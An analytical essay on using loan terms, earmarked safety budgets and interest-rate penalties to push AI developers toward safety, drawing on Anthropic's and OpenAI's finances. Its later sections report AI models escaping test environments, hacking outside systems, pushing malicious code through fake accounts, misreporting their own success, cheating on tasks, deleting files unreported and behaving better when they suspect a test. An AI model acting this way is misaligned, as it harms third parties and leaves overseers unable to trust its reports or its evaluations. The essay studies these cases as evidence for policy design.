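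Suppose the banks had added a safety step-up of 25 basis points to Anthropic's $15 billion credit facility. If Anthropic drew the full amount and missed its target, it would owe an extra $37.5 million a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $16,956 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), so the annual penalty would equal about five hours of sales. A company with this much cash can also usually cancel a credit facility whenever it likes, so Anthropic could repay the banks and end the commitment.

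The banks also had other reasons to be agreeable. Reuters' *Anthropic's pre-IPO credit facility set to exceed $10 billion, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) described banks competing for position around the deal as the listing approached, and Outlook Business' *Anthropic may expand credit facility beyond 10 bn ahead of IPO* explained that several of them hoped for roles in the listing. The underwriters' discount was about 56 cents a share, or roughly $550 million. At a margin of 125 basis points, lenders would need almost three years to earn as much from a fully drawn facility. Bank of America had previously refused to lend to OpenAI, and TMTPost attributes its change of mind partly to the same hope. A bank that lends to win a larger contract is unlikely to insist on an awkward clause about model testing.

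Lenders have not even insisted on complete financial information. When the rating agency KBRA rated Anthropic BB+ in June, one notch below investment grade, it had figures for revenue and adjusted operating income, and the company's own second-quarter forecast. Xu reports that KBRA had no figures for free cash flow and used a "risk score" instead of a full financial model. Investors who bought the junior chip debt on that basis might have accepted a safety report, but they probably would not have refused to lend without one.

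In its amended filing of 2 November, Anthropic put its purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026) gives a later total of $900.9 billion through 2045, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. The amount due in those 12 months is slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter.

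Blackstone, a large investment firm, told its own investors that Anthropic could get a rating below investment grade, having earlier expected a better one, according to EconoTimes' *FT: Blackstone Says Anthropic Could Get Below-Investment-Grade Rating After IPO* (2026). Rao (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs*, reported in September that bankers were pressing for investment-grade ratings for both OpenAI and Anthropic. If a developer's growth slows while its bills keep coming due, it may need lenders badly enough to accept terms it would refuse today. But it would then be short of money, which is a bad time to start a safety programme, and its lenders would probably use their new bargaining power to get collateral rather than safety terms.

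Still, few other outsiders could obtain a binding promise. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by its founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, and a trust elects most of the board. Public shareholders cannot outvote either. A lender with a right of consent could at least veto the decisions that right covers.

### What lenders lose when a developer fails

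Lenders care about repayment rather than public safety, but an accident, or a regulator's response to one, could close the business and leave them unpaid.

If careless practices add one percentage point to the yearly chance that a developer is shut down, and a shutdown would cost its banks 60% of a $15 billion loan, the carelessness costs the banks an expected $90 million a year, or 60 basis points of the loan. That is more than twice the usual step-up, and self-interested banks should want to charge it, provided they can tell careless developers from careful ones.

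Lenders can get some information from developers' own disclosures. Anthropic's filings now list its safety policy among the risk factors. In the amendment of 2 November, the company warned that it might "imminently meet" the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and in a later amendment it stated that it had. Rijo explains that crossing the threshold triggers extra safety rules. Lenders have commercial reasons to track these rules, since they could delay a product.

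The banks' losses are a small part of the total, however. If the same accident would cost the public $500 billion, the extra one percentage point of risk has an expected cost to everyone else of $5 billion a year, about 55 times what it costs the banks. A lender with collateral, or with Broadcom backing the borrower, loses even less. Lenders also lose money only when the harm affects the developer's finances, so damage that nobody traces to a particular model costs them nothing, and a developer that hides an incident may protect its creditors.

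A safety pause would set lenders' interests against the public's, at least in the short run, because it would cut the revenue that repays the debt. Some of Anthropic's financing already rewards growth. According to Rijo, Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, though the targets are redacted in the published contract. A developer deciding whether to delay a model would have to weigh a $37.5 million interest penalty for missing a safety target against the possible loss of access to $30 billion.

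## Ring-fencing money for AI safety research

A lender that doubts whether anyone can measure a developer's safety could pay for safety work instead, much as a green bond pays for wind farms. Suppose a developer borrows $1 billion for five years and promises to spend it on safety research, at $200 million a year. The case for such a loan rests on four premises:

1. Safety research gets too little money.
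2. The earmarked money would add to what the developer spends anyway.
3. Outsiders can check the spending.
4. The research makes AI less dangerous.

It needs all four, because new and fully audited spending does no good if the research fails, and the loan can't be credited with successful research that the developer would have paid for anyway.

### What counts as safety research

A wind farm is easy to recognise, but safety research has no agreed boundary. These are the main candidates:

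| Work | What it involves | Why a developer might pay for it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Studying a model's internal workings to learn why it behaves as it does | It can help engineers find faults, though few customers would pay for it directly |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Measuring whether a model could help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon | The developer's own policy may call for it before a release |
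| Security | Preventing theft of the model, and keeping models inside their test environments | The model is one of the company's most valuable assets |
| Monitoring | Watching models at work for signs of misbehaviour | An incident could drive customers away |
| Instruction-following | Training models to do what people ask of them | Customers want it |

Instruction-following is the hardest to classify because a model that ignores its instructions could do serious harm but is also a bad product. Research aimed at extreme risks can overlap with product work too. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set out a plan to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that would work out how to make other AI systems follow human intent. A system that good at research would presumably be useful for many other tasks.

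*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of overlap. The paper combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, then checked whether models with higher scores also ranked higher on safety benchmarks. The correlation with capability was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-step questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so these two "alignment" benchmarks measure something very close to general ability. Both also correlated about as strongly with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore raise its alignment scores by training a bigger model and present the result as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

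These two benchmarks are fairly easy to criticize as measures of safety. Both reward helpful answers, and few safety researchers would treat a high rank in Chatbot Arena as proof that a model is safe. But Ren and colleagues also found high correlations for many other safety benchmarks, and found it hard to predict which ones wouldn't have them. They tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

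One proposal defines safety research as a set of goals that can be measured separately from general improvements in capability. A lender could adopt that definition, but an auditor would struggle to apply it, because the test is how closely a benchmark's scores correlate with general capability across dozens of models, whereas the auditor has to classify a salary or an hour of computing. If nobody can predict which benchmarks will turn out to be independent of capability, a list of eligible work agreed at signing will contain some mistakes.

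Safety research that also makes models more useful is still valuable, but the developer already has a commercial reason to pay for it, so the lender's money is less likely to fund work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. As a compromise, the contract could give each type of work a weight. It might count all spending on interpretability, half of spending on security and none on instruction-following. The weights would be somewhat arbitrary, but the two sides would at least agree on them before the developer had a target to meet.

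### Whether safety research gets too little money

The best-known proposal for a safety budget is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), in which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They cited an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety. Publication share is a poor guide to spending, since developers keep much of their capabilities work secret and publish their safety work more freely. The one-third figure seems to be a judgement about priorities, not an estimate of what the research would cost.

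The research organisation Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. Ring-fencing a third of the training bill alone would set aside nearly $1.4 billion for safety research. Epoch AI divides spending into computing for research, other computing, staff and everything else, so its breakdown does not show how much Anthropic spent on safety.

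Developers have disclosed scattered safety figures that measure different things. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (Askayo, 2026) reports that Anthropic named safety and interpretability research among the purposes of a 2026 funding round, alongside more computing power and product growth. Much more money may be going to monitoring. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI's new system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If it covered work that used $1 billion of computing a year, it would cost $200 million, as much as the imaginary loan provides. But that is an operating cost, and OpenAI had already decided to bear it without charging customers.

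Outside assessments are also suggestive at best. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Low spending could explain a failing grade, but so could managers who don't want to do safety work.

The stronger argument for the first premise is theoretical. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, treat AI risk as a market failure in which companies neither measure the risks properly nor put a price on the harm to others. A developer that considers only its own losses will spend too little on preventing accidents that mainly harm the public. Some developers care about more than their own losses, but the argument makes the premise likely even without budget figures. It doesn't establish that money is what safety researchers lack, since they may be shorter of experienced colleagues or chips.

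### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI has made the most specific promise of safety resources of any frontier developer so far, but the complaint there was still a shortage of chips. On 5 July 2023 it announced a new team, Superalignment, led by its cofounder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to find a way to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the effort a share of its computing power: "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It said the team's work would be in addition to its existing safety work.

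By May 2024 Sutskever and Leike had resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25 people. Six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received anything close to the promised amount (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The team got its computing power through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and senior executives routinely refused its requests for more between reviews. The team published research on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

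OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. His sources were anonymous, but they agreed on the central point, and Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A later New Yorker investigation, as summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share of compute at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. The team did not know whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until a large allocation at the end. If OpenAI had secured, for example, 100,000 chips by July 2023, 20% a year would have given the team 20,000 chips for four years, or 80,000 chip-years of computing, while 5% a year would have given it 20,000 chip-years.

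The baseline mattered even more. OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured "to date". Many readers probably took this to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power, which a South China Morning Post headline said the mission would "eat". OpenAI's total then grew enormously, and Epoch AI later estimated it at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. If the 100,000 chips in the example were H100s, the team's 20,000 would be 1.2% of that later total, and OpenAI would still have kept its promise in full.

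Growth in OpenAI's computing power does not explain the gap between the promised 20% and the reported 1% to 2%, because Kahn's sources compared the team's allocation with the July 2023 amount specifically. Even if the reported figure were a share of a growing total, that total would have had to grow at least tenfold in the roughly ten months the team existed for the allocation to equal 20% of the 2023 amount.

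Three more terms needed definitions. "Secured" could refer to chips already running or to contracts for future delivery. "Compute" did not distinguish an hour on an old chip from an hour on a new one, which can do several times as much work. And OpenAI wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute", which would have allowed it to count work done outside Superalignment.

A lender's lawyers would have asked for a fixed number of chip-hours each quarter, on a named type of chip, for listed purposes. They would also have asked that someone outside the company have the right to see the figures and complain. A $200 million budget, however well drafted, would not have helped the team if executives had still given the chips to someone else. Money may not have been the constraint, so an earmark for safety at a frontier developer should probably guarantee computing time as well as dollars.

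### What a spending floor would add

Suppose the developer in the example spends $300 million a year on safety research before it takes out the loan. It could respond to the earmark in several ways, shown here in millions of dollars a year.

| What the developer does | Reported safety spending | Safety spending on the old definition and prices | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigns the loan to its existing budget | 300 | 300 | 0 |
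| Accepts a floor of 500 and meets it honestly | 500 | 500 | 200 |
| Accepts the floor but relabels 150 of product work | 500 | 350 | 50 |
| Relabels 150 and charges safety researchers 50 more for the same chips | 500 | 300 | 0 |

Because money is fungible, earmarked debt adds no safety research if the company assigns it to projects it had already planned, just as a green bond adds nothing if it is matched to wind farms the utility was already going to build. This outcome seems especially likely at a company with plenty of cash. By Mowshowitz's figures, $1 billion was less than 1% of what Anthropic had on hand before its share sale, so Anthropic would hardly have needed a loan to fund a safety project it wanted.

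A spending floor, meaning a minimum for total safety spending, deals with this by covering the developer's own money too. If the floor is the old budget plus the loan, the developer has to spend $500 million a year. But the floor gives it a reason to stretch the definition of safety:

real increase = floor − previous spending − relabelled work

With $150 million of relabelled product work, the increase is $50 million (500 − 300 − 150), and the lender would get 25 cents of new research for each dollar of the loan. The developer could do this without inventing anything, by moving engineers who train models to follow instructions into a department with "safety" in its name and giving a reasonable explanation for the move.

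The lender can ensure that the developer gains nothing by relabelling if it applies any new definition of safety spending to the old budget as well. If that $150 million of product work counts as safety now, it also counted before the loan, so previous spending was $450 million and the floor should rise to $650 million. The lender needs detailed accounts from before the loan to do this, and should obtain them before signing.

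Even without relabelling, a fixed floor would add less safety spending as the developer grew. Rijo reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times its level a year earlier. If the developer's safety budget would have grown by only 30% a year without the loan, it would have reached $390 million in the first year and $507 million in the second. The $500 million floor would then add $110 million in the first year and nothing in the other four, a total of 11 cents per dollar borrowed.

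The lender could instead set the floor as a share of all research spending, so that it grows with the company. This avoids the main weakness of OpenAI's fixed baseline, but the developer could lower the floor by recording some of its research as product engineering. A lender would do best to set the floor at the higher of a fixed dollar amount and a share of research spending.

### Checking the spending

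Auditors are good at checking salaries and supplier invoices. But much of a frontier developer's research cost is computing power, which one part of the company provides to another at a price the company sets.

That price has a wide plausible range. Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, and according to its filing, as quoted by Rijo, this "currently costs significantly more" than comparable computing under its multi-year contracts. A company with both kinds has to decide which kind its safety researchers used. If they use 50 million chip-hours a year, the bill is $100 million at $2 an hour and $150 million at $3. By switching to the higher price, the developer can report another $50 million of safety spending without running any more experiments. In the last row of the table, the developer meets the floor this way and adds no research.

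A contract could prevent this by fixing the internal price at the company's average cost and requiring a separate report of chip-hours by chip type. The developer's systems should record which team ran each job, so an auditor with access to them could check the totals.

Staff numbers used to be a useful second check, but they mean less when AI systems do much of the work. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 3.1 workdays by AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, for each human workday, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). If safety research followed the same pattern, a team of 100 people would get 310 agent-workdays each day, and staff numbers would leave out about three quarters of the total workdays. Nobody knows how much research an agent-workday is worth, and it may be worth less than a human one.

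The developer would also have to set a price for its safety team's use of its own AI. If it charged what outside customers pay, the profit margin would count as safety spending. Charging only the cost of running the model would avoid that. As AI gets cheaper, $500 million will buy far more experiments in the fifth year than in the first, though perhaps not more people able to judge whether the results are right. A lender might therefore want a minimum for human researchers' time as well as for chip-hours.

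Defining safety spending as the budget of a particular team would be simpler, but teams change. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If a loan had earmarked money for that team, the lender and borrower would have been arguing about whether it still existed.

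Outsiders may soon be better placed to settle such questions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, a dispute procedure and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Although these assessors examine models rather than budgets, someone who can read the research and talk to the people doing it is much better able than an accountant to notice that a "safety" project is really product work.

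With that kind of access, the third premise looks reasonable, because an assessor could verify the quantities quite well and catch at least the more blatant relabelling.

### Whether the research reduces danger

Verified research may still achieve nothing. Five years of interpretability work, for example, might not lead to a method that anyone can use.

Uncertainty alone is a weak objection. Governments and companies routinely fund uncertain research because a few successes can make up for many failures. Findings can also spread between companies. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to share the results of its alignment work broadly and considered it important to help with the safety of other companies' models. A lender who cares about the public gets more from a finding that works across the industry than from a safer model at one company.

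A more serious objection is that a developer may use better safety methods to move faster, which the earmark does not prevent. If a new monitoring tool halves the risk from each model, and the developer responds by releasing a model that would otherwise be twice as risky, the public is no safer. Similarly, a test that reveals a dangerous capability helps only if somebody acts on the result, and the earmark does not require anyone to do so.

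Some safety work has a more direct effect. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and got into the systems of the software company Hugging Face. Constantin reports that OpenAI later stopped part of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and tested them with simulated attacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists securing research environments and expanding monitoring among the company's responses. It is easy to see how this work could prevent another breach.

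But OpenAI did it without an earmarked loan. This points to a trade-off between additionality and effectiveness. A developer already has reason to pay for safety work that clearly prevents costly incidents. The work it would neglect tends to be more speculative, or to protect people other than its customers. A lender that wants both additionality and effectiveness should look for work that fairly clearly benefits the public but does little for the company, such as tests for rare but catastrophic misuse, or tools that the developer would give to its competitors.

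### Who should hold the money

The simplest arrangement is an account inside the developer with its own ledger. Safety researchers would keep their access to the newest models and could work alongside the people who build them. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reported that OpenAI had moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research arm instead of keeping them "cloistered". He thought critics had good reason to be sceptical, but the change has some merit, because researchers who work far from a model's developers may find it hard to influence the model. With an internal account, however, the same executives control both the safety money and everything that competes with it.

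A separate institute or trust could receive the full $1 billion at the start, so the research would not stop if the developer later changed its mind. But the institute would earn no revenue, so someone else would have to repay the lenders. The International Finance Facility for Immunisation solves this problem by selling bonds backed by long-term pledges from donor governments and using the proceeds for vaccine programmes. It has funded vaccines this way for two decades (ICMA, *Quarterly Report*, 2026). An AI developer could make a similar binding pledge to a safety institute. At 5% interest, five equal yearly payments of about $231 million would repay $1 billion.

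Even this would not guarantee additional research. The developer could cut its own safety budget by $200 million a year and point to the institute as proof of its commitment, so the lender would still need to require a minimum level of internal safety spending. The institute might also struggle to use the money well. $200 million a year is nearly 27 times OpenAI's grant to The Alignment Project, and OpenAI said that grant helped make the fund one of the largest dedicated efforts of its kind. OpenAI also argued that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs their most advanced models and a lot of computing power. This is largely true, though it is also a convenient argument for a developer to make. The pledge would have to include access to models and guaranteed chip-hours, or the institute would be limited to research that doesn't need them.

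Legal separation does not ensure independence either. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has 11 directors, and all but two are also directors of the company, according to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*. Anthropic describes the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust as financially disinterested, but the trust's special shares carry no economic rights, so they give it no money to spend on research. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A trust that held safety money would need trustees from outside the company, including some who could judge the research.

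Such a trust could let the developer's own researchers do most of the work. It would hold the $1 billion and pay the developer each quarter for research that an assessor had confirmed. If the developer completed only $150 million of approved work in a year, the trust would give that year's remaining $50 million to outside researchers, and the developer would still owe the lenders the full amount.

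## Tying the interest rate to a developer's safety outcomes

A developer could spend every dollar of an earmarked loan on safety research and still release a model that hurts people. A lender that cares mainly about the harm could let the developer spend the money as it likes, but charge more interest if the developer's AI turns out to be dangerous. For example, the same five-year, $1 billion loan at 5% could have no earmark, but its rate would rise by 50 basis points if the developer missed an agreed safety target. That would add $5 million a year in interest.

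Tying the interest rate to safety outcomes can only make AI safer if somebody can measure those outcomes and the developer can influence them. The extra interest must also be large enough to change the developer's behavior, and the developer must report its results honestly even though bad ones cost it money. All four conditions are less likely to hold for AI than for a power company's emissions.

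### Three things a lender could measure

The most direct indicator is the harm a developer's models have already caused, such as the number of times they have broken into other people's computers. It measures what the lender wants to prevent, so the developer can improve the figure only by preventing incidents or hiding them. But the worst incidents are rare, and the lender learns of the danger only after the damage is done.

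Test scores are available before anyone gets hurt. An evaluator can put a model into hundreds of artificial situations and count how often it misbehaves, which gives the lender plenty of data. But the model may behave differently in real situations.

The lender could also check whether the developer followed its own procedures, such as testing each model before release and keeping its monitoring running. The developer controls this almost completely, and an auditor can verify most of it. But a rate that depends on procedures rewards actions rather than outcomes, so it has the same weakness as an earmark.

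### Five quiet years

Suppose a developer's models cause serious incidents at random, at an average rate of 0.1 a year, or one a decade. Then

chance of at least one incident = 1 − e^(−rate × years)

The chance over the five-year loan is 39%. It is 22% for a developer with half the annual rate, 0.05.

Now suppose the developer owes a single penalty of $25 million if any serious incident occurs, equal to 50 basis points of interest over the full five years. Halving the danger lowers the chance of paying by about 17 percentage points, which saves the developer about $4.3 million in expectation. The penalty therefore gives the developer a reason to spend at most that much on halving the danger, on top of what it would spend for other reasons.

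An ordinary step-up would give the developer even less financial incentive to reduce the danger, because the higher rate would start only after an incident. If the incident came at the end of the fourth year, the developer would pay one year of extra interest, or $5 million. Halving the chance of an incident would save the developer about $2.4 million, averaged over all possible incident dates.

If halving the danger cost $100 million, and the developer had no other reason to do it, the penalty would have to be about $580 million, more than half of the loan. A developer with other ways to raise money would have little reason to sign such a contract.

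A lender also learns very little from the record of incidents. Suppose it starts out thinking a developer is equally likely to have the higher incident rate or the lower one. After five years without an incident, it should put the chance of the lower rate at 56%, and it would need about 44 such years to be 90% sure. If there is at least one incident in the five years, the chance of the lower rate is still 36%. Models also change so quickly that much of a five-year record would concern models that hardly anybody still uses.

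Real incidents may not be independent, although the formula treats them as if they are. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner. In each case, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Four incidents with such similar causes are weaker evidence about a developer than four unrelated ones.

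The count of four is itself debatable. One of the incidents consisted of four separate runs of the same test against the same target, so there were seven runs in all. In another, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. At $25 million each, the penalty would be $100 million if the contract counted incidents and $175 million if it counted runs, so a contract with a penalty for each event would need to define "event" carefully.

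### Counting smaller failures

A lender could avoid the shortage of data by counting minor misbehaviour, which is common. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, AI systems that write and change software with little supervision. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in a similar share. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it could not convert.

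At a rate of 2%, about 172 of 8,600 sessions would be bad. If a developer halved that rate, the count would fall to about 86, a far larger drop than chance would explain. A lender could detect that improvement in months, but it could take decades to be as confident that the risk of disasters had fallen.

A developer could teach its agents to stop overstating their success without making them any less likely to attack a power grid. The two behaviors may well be related, since both can come from an agent pursuing its task too single-mindedly, but nobody knows how closely. A lender that tied the interest rate to the minor failures would give the developer a reason to work on those first.

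Public complaints are an even rougher measure. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports of misbehaving agents. A language model sorted the reports by type and severity, rating 79% negligible or minor and 3.4% severe. A developer that doubled its customers could also double its complaints without any change in its models, so a lender would also need the number of sessions, which usually only the developer has.

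### What test scores can show

Insurers face a similar shortage of useful records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that data on past losses will always lag behind AI, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. The paper suggests that insurers use performance test results in place of loss data, much as cyber insurers use the results of simulated break-ins. For society-wide disasters, however, it recommends separate arrangements, including catastrophe bonds and government guarantees. So even supporters of pricing by test score don't propose to rely on it for the harms that would most worry a lender concerned with AI safety.

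The best public data on cheating by agents come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. At the other end, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). One agent, asked to free space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

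These results have advantages for a lender. An outsider runs the tests, whereas most public safety data come from developers' own evaluations (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). The outsider also keeps the test items private, so developers cannot easily train their models on them. Finally, luck is unlikely to explain a gap between models as large as that between 0.8% and 62.8%.

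Smaller gaps are harder to measure reliably. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested several models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates for three OpenAI models as 11.4%, 12.6% and 14.1%. In a test of that size, a model with a true cheating rate of 12% could score from about 9% to 15%. If the target were 10% or less, the model would have about a 9% chance of passing by luck. If its developer could take the test ten times and submit the best result, that chance would rise to about 60%, so the contract should fix the number of attempts in advance.

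It is also unclear which model's score should count as the developer's. Gray Swan found cheating in 8.0% of runs for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A lender could use the newest model's score, the worst score or an average. If Neon did 70% of the work and Flash the rest, the average weighted by use would be 24.4%. Weighting by use seems fairest for everyday misbehaviour. The worst model's score may matter more for rare disasters, because even a model with few users can do great damage.

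A good score on one kind of test doesn't guarantee a good score on another. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they trust, more often than previous OpenAI models had. Astra is an earlier model in the same series as Gray Swan's best performer. The two results concern different versions, so they don't contradict each other, but a contract that used only the cheating score would not have accounted for the attacks.

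### Models that notice the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, tools for reading the model's internal workings suggested that in about 29% of the transcripts it suspected a test but didn't write that it did, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

Suppose a model misbehaves 30% of the time when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. If it recognises half of the tests, it misbehaves in 15% of them. If the next version recognises 90% of the tests and is otherwise identical, it misbehaves in 3%. The lender would then charge the developer a lower interest rate, although the new version would be just as dangerous to users.

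Something like this may have happened with the Claude models. AISI (2026) reports that in July 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, and the model went outside it, submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. When AISI later replayed the scenario in simulation, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

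Anthropic's own replications have the same limitation. In a simulation of a misconfigured hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This would look like excellent progress in a loan report. But when Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The company is therefore cautious about what the results imply for the real world.

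In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated, and that it often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

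A lender can therefore learn more from bad results than from good ones. A model that attacks strangers in a test has shown that it can behave this way, while a model that does not may only have recognised the test. This is a reason for raising the interest rate after a bad score rather than lowering it after a good one. A discount would also reward the developer for making its models better at spotting tests, even if it did so unintentionally. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and attempts by auditors to provoke bad behaviour, and explains where each falls short. A lender would be wise to combine methods too, although three imperfect measures are harder to turn into one interest rate than a single measure is.

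### Procedures and self-assessment

Checking procedures avoids the problem of test awareness, because the auditor examines the company rather than the model. A lender could add 50 basis points to the interest rate if the developer released a model without the promised tests or let its safeguards lapse.

A developer can break such a promise without knowing it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous material (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). If a loan had required a certificate each quarter that the classifiers were working, the company could have signed at least three wrong ones in good faith. An auditor who only read the certificates would have missed the gap, so the lender would want somebody to test the safeguards directly.

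The same report included Anthropic's own grades for the main dangers from its models. Two of the four grades rose, though neither went above "low". A step-up triggered by a grade of "moderate" would be easy to write, but Anthropic would then have $5 million a year at stake in grades it awards itself, so it would be a little more likely to grade any borderline case "low".

Even a conscientious developer may judge its own risks differently from an outsider. One of the graded dangers was that AI would speed up AI research, which could leave less time to find and fix problems in each new model. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, concluded that the August report had understated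 the acceleration.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from May, had already raised a related objection to the previous report. It noted that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automated it completely. METR wrote a second version to take account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. That kind of exchange probably improves a risk report, but it is less suitable for setting an interest rate, which requires one figure by a fixed date. If the threshold were two, and METR and Anthropic reasonably disagreed about whether research was moving 1.9 or 2.1 times as fast, $5 million a year would depend on whose estimate was used.

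The simplest answer is to let the outside reviewer decide. A borrower would accept that more readily if the contract specified the reviewer, the evidence and the method. The contract would also have to give the reviewer enough access to form an independent view, since a reviewer who sees only the developer's report can criticise its reasoning but has trouble producing an alternative figure.

### Whose models and whose mistakes

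A developer has a lot of influence over how its models behave, but other people set them up and use them. In the AISI incident, for example, Anthropic had trained the model, Mythos 5, but AISI had chosen the settings. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. Under those conditions, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

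Anthropic might fairly object to paying a penalty for that incident. Yet the incident showed how its model can behave, and the model might misbehave when a customer uses it too. The bigger problem is that a developer that has to pay when an outside test goes wrong will hesitate to let outsiders run demanding tests, which are the most useful. A sensible contract would exclude incidents in approved outside tests from the penalty but still require the developer to report them to the lender.

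Anthropic bears more responsibility for the four incidents it disclosed itself, because they happened in tests it regularly runs before a release, although its partner had built the tests. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. It has since set requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models without the usual safeguards, so it can control at least some of its partners' mistakes through its contracts.

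A contract that covered only models on sale would exclude two of these four incidents. One involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The other involved an internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, which broke into outside accounts and stopped after it recognised that they were real. When Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the company thinks it may have stopped the first time by luck.

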